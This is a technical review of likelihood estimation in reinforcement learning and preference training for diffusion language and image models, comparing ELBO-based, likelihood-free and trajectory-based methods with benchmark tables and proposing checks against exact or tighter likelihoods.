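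A stress test supports the idea that noise in the ratios contributes to collapse. The researchers exaggerated the variance of the ratios for some responses by combining masks that are easy to fill with masks that are hard to fill. ESPO, which had previously collapsed late in training, then collapsed immediately, while StableDRL lost only a little reward. Yu, Xu and colleagues, in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, also warn that noisy ELBO-based ratios can destabilise training, especially when rewards are high. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, reduce the variance of the likelihood estimate by pruning redundant parts of the generation process.

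But exponentiated noise cannot be the only cause of collapse, because Zhong and colleagues also saw one with an ordinary policy gradient, where the ratio is fixed at 1. SPG, which uses no ratio, deteriorated in their runs with and without the added noise, and they attribute this to outdated samples that SPG does not correct for. ESPO also collapsed, although it divides the ELBO difference by the response length. For 256 tokens, an error of 10 in that difference changes ESPO's ratio by only 4%. The analysis of exploding ratios uses the undivided difference, so it does not directly explain ESPO's collapse.

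Training can also collapse in ordinary language models, even though their likelihoods are exact. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* describes such a collapse when training takes one update per batch. The importance ratio then always equals 1, so clipping never limits the updates. A collapse in a diffusion model is therefore weak evidence against the ELBO unless a comparable run with exact likelihoods remains stable.

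The study also does not support the claim Tang and colleagues cite it for, at least on the gap, because it treats the difference between two exact ELBOs as the true change in the policy and examines only the noise around that difference.

### Matching the denoiser's outputs

Tang and colleagues respond to these problems by removing the likelihood ratio altogether. Their method is guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD). Like DPO, it starts from a formula for the best policy, here the old policy tilted towards responses with high advantage. They apply the same tilt to the denoiser, the network's prediction of the response $x$ from a masked copy $z$:

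$$p^*(x \mid z) \propto p_{\mathrm{old}}(x \mid z)\,\exp\big(\psi A(x)\big),$$

where $\psi$ sets the strength of the tilt. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the current denoiser and this target. Without an optional penalty towards the reference model, and with the target's normalising constant ignored, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,z}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid z)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x \mid z)} - \psi A(x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

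If $\psi A$ is 0.4, the log-probability of the hidden tokens should rise by 0.4 in each masked copy. If $\psi A$ is −0.6, the log-probability should fall by 0.6 and no further. A second version, token-level logit centralisation, subtracts the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary at each position to remove the normalising constant from the target.

The next table compares both versions with the paper's strongest ELBO-based baseline for each task, which is SPG for GSM8K and HumanEval-Plus (a stricter version of HumanEval) and ESPO for the other tasks. Scores are averages over three response lengths.

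| Model and task | ELBO-based | GDSD | GDSD, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, Sudoku | 71.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream, Countdown | 66.8 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 84.2 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval-Plus | 35.0 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 42.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 |

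GDSD's results on Dream are impressive, but they do not show that the bias of the ELBO limited ESPO's performance. On Countdown, GDSD without centralisation scores only 0.7 points higher than ESPO, and centralisation adds another 16. ESPO itself gained 36 points over d1 on the same task. On LLaDA the differences are mostly small, and each version of GDSD scores lower than an ELBO-based method on at least one task.

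GDSD also changes the loss. ESPO clips a ratio, while GDSD fits a target by least squares, much as PAR does for images. The target limits how far training can push down any response. In the example of the two orders, an ELBO-based update can keep lowering the ELBO of a poor response by sharply reducing its probability under the rarer order. GDSD pushes a prediction back up once it has fallen below the target, and does so separately for each masked copy. This loss could improve results even if the ELBO were exact.

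The method is also closer to the ELBO than the description "likelihood-free" implies. It uses the same denoising log-probabilities on the same kind of randomly masked copies. At the first update of a round, the gradient of the uncentralised loss is $-2\psi A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid z)$, which is the gradient of an ELBO-based policy update apart from a constant and the weights on the masking levels. Tang and colleagues argue that the gap and sampler mismatch never enter the loss because it contains no likelihood ratio, but if random masks weight contexts wrongly, this first update does too. The target is also approximate because the advantage depends on the whole response, while the denoiser predicts each hidden token independently.

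StableDRL is a useful check because it keeps the ELBO-based ratio. On LLaDA it averaged 91.5 on Sudoku, 83.5 on Countdown, 84.2 on GSM8K and 41.8 on MATH500, about as good as GDSD on all four. However, StableDRL trained all the weights, while GDSD trained a small set of added parameters on these tasks. A direct test would compare an ELBO-based ratio with the denoiser's outputs in the same squared loss, using the same sampler and training budget.

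Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. For wd1, a baseline that weights responses by their advantages, Ou and colleagues report an average Sudoku accuracy of 23.1 on LLaDA, Zhong and colleagues report 29.2, and Tang and colleagues report 53.9. A lead of a few points therefore means little when the scores come from different papers.

### Scoring the steps the sampler took

Trajectory-based methods avoid both the gap and sampler mismatch by scoring the steps that produced the response. If $S_k$ is the set of tokens revealed at step $k$ from the partly masked state $z_k$, the log-probability of the token choices along the path is

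$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in S_k}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid z_k).$$

A full treatment also includes the probability of choosing the positions. This requires one pass for every sampling step, often 128 or more for a response of 256 tokens. *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceRL, which trains on these paths and adds a value model that predicts rewards. According to Tang and colleagues, TraceRL merges neighbouring steps to save computation but loses some accuracy as a result.

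In *d-TreeRPO*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran several methods on LLaDA with the same hardware. The accuracies are for 256-token responses, and the times are for one batch of Sudoku training.

| Method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 12.9 | 31.3 | 79.8 | 34.1 | 109 |
| GDPO | 25.7 | 64.1 | 81.1 | 37.0 | 153 |
| TraceRL | 25.6 | 50.4 | 80.3 | 35.6 | 604 |
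| d-TreeRPO | 92.9 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 37.7 | 598 |

TraceRL scores the sampler's own path, yet GDPO matched or beat it on all four tasks while taking a quarter of the time per batch. Another group ran both methods for this comparison, so the settings may suit one better than the other.

In a second comparison, Zhong and colleagues trained SDAR-8B, which writes in blocks of four tokens. They use an attention pattern that scores all blocks in one pass, with earlier blocks visible and the current block's answers hidden. With greedy sampling, StableDRL reached 79.2 on MATH500 and 92.4 on GSM8K, against 78.5 and 92.3 for a model trained with TraceRL. With random sampling, its lead was 2.8 points on MATH500 and 0.9 on GSM8K. A block of four tokens has only 24 possible orders, so the bound has little room to be loose. The conference abstract of *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language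 Models* reports a 25.6% improvement on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. This is a relative gain, from 13.3% to 16.7%, and amounts to one more correct answer.

Pan and colleagues' own method, d-TreeRPO, uses partial paths without scoring every step. For each prompt, the model writes four versions of the first half of the response, then four continuations of each, for 16 complete responses. The value of a first half is the average reward of its continuations. Its advantage is that value minus the average value of all four first halves, so the training signal distinguishes a good beginning from a good ending. If the four first halves have values of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, their advantages are 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25.

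d-TreeRPO estimates the likelihood with a single pass, as d1 does, but starts from the half-finished response when scoring the second half. Pan and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks as the model becomes more confident. They therefore add a loss that sharpens the predictions late in training, when exploration matters less.

The remaining error is large. After training, the logarithm of each token's single-pass probability differed from the logarithm of its average probability over 32 random orders by 1.25 to 1.45 on average, depending on the task, which is a factor of about four per token. The average over random orders also doesn't match the sampler, because the model chooses positions by confidence when it generates.

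The method still learned Sudoku well despite this crude estimate. Without the sharpening loss, the average error there rose from 1.25 to 2.64, and accuracy fell from 92.9 to 89.8. When Pan and colleagues instead kept the tree but gave every token the final reward of its response, accuracy fell to 22.4.

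## Checking the bound against tighter and exact likelihoods

The most direct test of the ELBO would be to compute preference scores twice on the same pairs, once from ELBOs and once from exact likelihoods or much tighter bounds. No published study appears to have done this. The tools exist, and although they require too much compute to use in every training step, they are practical for a few hundred pairs.

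### Exact likelihoods for continuous models

Every continuous diffusion process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow equation, which moves an image smoothly to a point in the noise distribution. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) uses it to compute exact likelihoods. With $v_\theta$ for the velocity that the network implies, the formula is

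$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

The first term is the Gaussian log-density of the endpoint. The second term corrects for stretching by the flow. Where the flow spreads neighbouring points apart on the way to the noise, the density is higher at the image than at the endpoint. A flow-matching model outputs $v_\theta$ directly, and for a diffusion model $v_\theta$ can be computed from the predicted noise.

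The divergence $\nabla\cdot v_\theta$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix of derivatives $J$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $J$ has 3,072 diagonal entries, too many to compute one at a time. The Skilling-Hutchinson estimator draws a random vector $\epsilon$ with mean zero and uncorrelated entries of variance one, and computes $\epsilon^\top J \epsilon$, which equals the sum on average. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has a diagonal sum of 5. The vector (1, 1) gives 10 and the vector (1, −1) gives 0, so each draw is off by 5 but their average is correct. Because the divergence enters the log-likelihood linearly, this noise averages out over repeated runs.

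Each such product takes about as much computation as one more pass of the network. The solver, a standard Runge-Kutta method, adapts its step size to a chosen tolerance ($10^{-5}$ in the paper), so the number of passes varies. Each step requires six new evaluations. If the solver takes 20 steps, one likelihood requires 120 evaluations and 120 products, equivalent to about 240 passes. A preference score uses four likelihoods, and averaging each over five runs, as the paper does for its test results, brings the total to 4,800 passes per pair. A Diffusion-DPO update uses four passes per pair. Checking 100 pairs takes 480,000 passes, roughly as many as the forward evaluations in 59 Diffusion-DPO updates.

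The result is exact only for the deterministic sampler, in the limit of many small steps. The ELBO bounds the likelihood of the *stochastic* sampler, which cannot be calculated exactly. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, prove that the two samplers produce the same distribution if the network matches the gradient of the log-density of a suitable diffusion process at every noise level. Real networks match it only approximately, and *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that a low denoising error then does not guarantee a high likelihood under the deterministic sampler. A disagreement between the ELBO and the deterministic sampler's likelihood can therefore come from the looseness of the bound or from the difference between the samplers.

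The formula works for any smooth velocity field, including one with guidance, so it can describe the guided sampler that people use in practice. For models such as Stable Diffusion, which run the diffusion on compressed codes, it gives the density of the code, not of the pixels.

### How far apart the two values are

Song and colleagues report both the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood for twelve training set-ups on each of two datasets of small images, which makes theirs the closest published check on the bound. They measure both in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. With the simplest treatment of pixel values, the bound was 0.10 to 0.13 bits per dimension worse than the exact value on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 to 0.08 worse on ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels.

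Preference training uses the log-likelihood of the whole image, so these small differences per dimension add up. Over 3,072 dimensions, 0.10 bits per dimension comes to 213 nats, and 0.13 comes to 277. Most of that would cancel in a preference score if training did not change it.

The same results suggest that training does change the gap between the bound and the exact likelihood. When models differed only in how the training loss was weighted, those with better bounds always had better exact likelihoods, so the bound ranked them correctly, but the two did not improve by the same amount. For the deeper network on ImageNet with one of the two noise processes, likelihood weighting with a better choice of noise levels improved the exact value from 3.86 to 3.82 bits per dimension and the bound only from 3.91 to 3.90. The gap grew by 0.03 bits per dimension, or about 64 nats per image (anywhere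 from about 20 to 110, given rounding in the published values). With $\beta = 0.1$, a change of 64 nats on the winner alone would shift the preference score by 6.4. Averages over a dataset cannot show how evenly such a change falls on winners and losers.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling* also gives an exact value for the model of Ho, Jain and Abbeel, whose paper Zhu and colleagues cite for their claim that the gap is negligible. The original bound was 3.75 bits, and the exact value is 3.28. The two figures are based on different treatments of pixel values, so the difference of 0.47 probably overstates the gap.

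### Tightening the bound with more samples

For any latent-variable model, one can get closer to the log-likelihood by averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced the bound

$$\mathcal{B}^{(n)}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n \sim q(z \mid x)}\Big[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x,z_i)}{q(z_i \mid x)}\Big].$$

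The importance-weighted bound draws $n$ latents $z_i$ from $q(z \mid x)$, averages the ratios $p(x, z_i)/q(z_i \mid x)$, and takes the expected logarithm of that average. With $n=1$ it is the ELBO. It never decreases as $n$ grows, and it approaches the log-likelihood if the ratios are bounded. VRPO averages the logarithms instead, which reduces noise but doesn't change the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood.

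The two-order example shows the effect. With two samples, both orders are left-first a quarter of the time, both are right-first a quarter of the time, and otherwise there is one of each:

$$\mathcal{B}^{(2)} = \tfrac14\log 0.9 + \tfrac12\log 0.5 + \tfrac14\log 0.1 = -0.949.$$

The next table adds the case where this text is the loser and training cuts its probability under the right-first order from 0.1 to 0.01.

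| Samples | Before training | After training | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ELBO) | −1.204 | −2.355 | 1.151 |
| 2 | −0.949 | −1.571 | 0.623 |
| 8 | −0.739 | −0.867 | 0.128 |
| 64 | −0.698 | −0.795 | 0.097 |
| Exact | −0.693 | −0.787 | 0.094 |

Eight samples would have been enough to show that most of the loser's apparent fall came from a widening gap between the bound and the log-likelihood. The tightened value is still a lower bound, so it reduces the problem of sign but does not remove it. *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) shows that this value equals an ordinary ELBO with a more complex distribution over the latent variables.

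Burda and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on handwritten digits and estimated their negative log-likelihoods with a 5,000-sample bound. Training with one sample gave 86.76. Averaging fifty samples outside the logarithm lowered this to 86.35, and averaging them inside lowered it to 84.78. When they trained the 84.78 model further with the ordinary ELBO, its negative log-likelihood rose to 86.02, so training on a loose bound can lower a model's likelihood. Their models had a trained $q$, which diffusion models lack, so the effect may differ in size there. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) reports that a tighter bound gives noisier gradients for the network that supplies $q$, but this drawback doesn't apply to diffusion models because their fixed corruption process has no such network.

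The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Computing each ratio requires the probability of a complete route, so scoring one random noise level or one random mask no longer works. For a 256-token text revealed one token at a time, 64 orders take 16,384 passes.

Even that may achieve little for large images. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) attributes the looseness of the bound to the spread of the likelihood estimate. If the logarithms of the ratios are roughly normal, a gap of 213 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21, and 64 samples would recover only about a fifth of the gap. A low estimate therefore proves little. Burda and colleagues show that a single estimate exceeds the true log-likelihood by $b$ or more with probability at most $e^{-b}$, which is 5% for $b=3$, so a high estimate is informative.

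### Adding up the orders of short texts

A masked diffusion model permits an exact calculation when the text is short. The number of orders grows very fast, but different orders pass through the same partly filled texts. For a text of $n$ tokens that the model reveals one at a time in random order, let $F(S)$ be the probability that it fills the set of positions $S$ first, and with the right tokens. Then $F(\emptyset)=1$ and

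$$F(S) = \frac{1}{n-|S|+1}\sum_{i \in S} F(S\setminus i)\; p_\theta\big(x^i \mid x_{S\setminus i}\big).$$

The value for the full set is the exact likelihood. In the two-token example, the model predicts the left token with probability 0.9 and the right with 0.2 when both are masked, so $F$ is 0.45 for the left position and 0.1 for the right. The model then predicts the remaining token with probability 1 if the left was revealed first and 0.5 if the right was, so the total is $0.45 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, as before.

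Computing the exact likelihood of an $n$-token text takes $2^n - 1$ passes, one for each version with at least one token masked. Ten tokens need 1,023 passes, rather than a separate calculation for each of 3.6 million orders, but twenty tokens need about a million. The calculation is more practical for models that generate text in small blocks. With blocks of four tokens, as in SDAR-8B, each block takes 15 passes, and a response of 256 tokens takes 960. This is few enough to compare exact and ELBO-based scores on hundreds of pairs, although the result describes a model that reveals tokens one at a time in random order within each block.

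If the sampler instead picks each position by a deterministic rule before it draws the token, each text has only one generation order to score, and one model pass per token gives the exact likelihood of the text as the model generates it. This check also removes sampler mismatch.

### Chains of thought as latent variables

The same bound appears in language models that have nothing to do with diffusion. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought $c$ before its answer, and many different chains can lead to the same answer. The probability of a reference answer $a^*$ is therefore a sum over all chains, which is as impossible to compute as a sum over denoising paths. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train on a lower bound instead, with a method called JEPO:

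$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid c_0) = \log \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid c_0, c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid c_0, c)\big],$$

where $c_0$ is the question. This is an ELBO in which the model's own distribution over chains plays the part of $q$. If half the chains give the answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the numbers are the same as for the two orders, with a bound of −1.204 on a log-likelihood of −0.693.

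The bound is tight when every chain of thought gives the answer the same probability. *RLP* (2025), which uses the bound during pre-training, notes that this happens when the model's answer does not depend on the chain. A higher bound can therefore result from better reasoning or from less dependence on it.

JEPO samples several chains, makes those that raise the probability of the reference answer more likely, and trains the model to give that answer after each chain. Its tighter bound puts the average over $n$ chains inside the logarithm, as Burda and colleagues do, so one poor chain among several good ones lowers the bound only slightly.

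Tang, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Both versions of the bound used four chains per update, so the test of tightness was fair. At the same distance from the reference model, the tighter bound gave noticeably higher accuracy on the training problems, and its value tracked accuracy more closely. On held-out problems, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well with the tighter bound as with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used a program to check answers. The 70-billion-parameter model reached about 70% with the tighter bound, slightly more than with reinforcement learning.

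Accuracy at a given distance from the reference model also rose as the number of chains increased from one to eight. This comparison is less controlled, because adding chains increases the data in each update as well as tightening the bound. The training objective is also not exactly the bound, since JEPO rescales and clips the weight on each chain and works best on MATH when the second part of the update has almost no weight.

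In a later experiment on Numina, a harder collection where at least 40% of the answers could not be checked by a program, JEPO and ordinary reinforcement learning both improved accuracy, but only JEPO raised the estimated likelihood of the reference answers. Accuracy can improve without that likelihood rising because a correct answer can take many forms, and a model may shift probability to a form that differs from the reference. On mathematical proofs, JEPO gave the reference proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did, but nobody judged the proofs that the trained models wrote.

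None of these experiments uses preference pairs. JEPO only raises the likelihood of good answers, where a lower bound is relatively safe. Its results make it plausible that a tighter bound would help with preferred answers, but they don't show what it would do for rejected ones. Experiments that use a multi-sample bound in DPO would test this, but there seem to be few or none.

### A procedure for judging a training run

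The tools above suggest four checks on a trained model, using preference pairs that were not part of its training data.

One check is to compute the ELBO-based score of each pair with 1, 8 and 64 random draws, using the same draws for the policy and the reference model, and count how often the sign changes. LLaDA 1.5's score variance was 44.0 with one draw (one masked copy) and 1.0 with eight. If the errors are roughly normal, a pair with a true ELBO-based score of 0.5 gets the right sign 53% of the time with one draw and 69% with eight. With 64 draws, the variance should fall to about 0.125, and the sign would be right 92% of the time. Bie and colleagues trained LLaDA2.0 with a single draw per ELBO, so this check is most useful for runs like theirs. For unpaired data, as in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, the same test applies to the margin of each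 response.

Image models usually need the calculation done twice, with the training weights to check whether training has ranked the pairs correctly, and with the likelihood weighting to compare ELBOs. These ELBO estimates are noisy, but Song and colleagues reduced the variance of a likelihood-weighted loss on CIFAR-10 from 98.48 to 0.068 by drawing noise levels from a better distribution and adjusting the weights to match.

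Scores based on the ELBO can be compared, on a subset of pairs, with scores from a better likelihood. Taking more draws cannot reveal the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, so this check needs the probability-flow formula, an importance-weighted bound or a sum over orders. Repeating it at several checkpoints shows how the error grows. A hundred pairs are enough for a first look. If the two scores agree in sign on 90 of them, the standard error of the agreement rate is three percentage points. It also helps to see whether the disagreements occur mainly on pairs with large ELBO-based scores, because the loss is nearly flat for those pairs and training on them has mostly stopped.

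Plotting winners and losers separately helps test the theory's prediction that the gap should widen mostly on losers. If it does, a loser's ELBO will fall much faster than its tighter likelihood. Plotting only the score would hide this, along with any fall in the winner's likelihood.

Even a perfect likelihood doesn't guarantee good samples, so human raters, or reward models not used in training, should compare samples from the sampler that users will run. Agreement between Diffusion-DPO's implicit reward and human choices can't replace this comparison, because a model can rank existing images well and still generate poor ones.

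The checks differ in how much published work supports them:

| Check | Precedent |
|---|---|
| More draws | Partial. Zhu and colleagues measured score variance with up to eight copies, but not changes of sign |
| Better likelihood | None found for preference scores. Song and colleagues compared averages over datasets |
| Winners and losers separately | Several groups have tracked denoising errors or step probabilities, but apparently not the gap |
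| Other judges | Common, though many studies rely on automatic scorers alone |

The order of the checks matters when a run goes wrong. If the scores keep changing sign at 64 draws, they are probably too noisy to compare with exact likelihoods yet. If they are stable but disagree with the exact ones, the likely causes are the gap, the weights or a difference between samplers. If they agree but the samples are still poor, the problem is probably in the preference data or the DPO loss, and a better likelihood estimate will not help.
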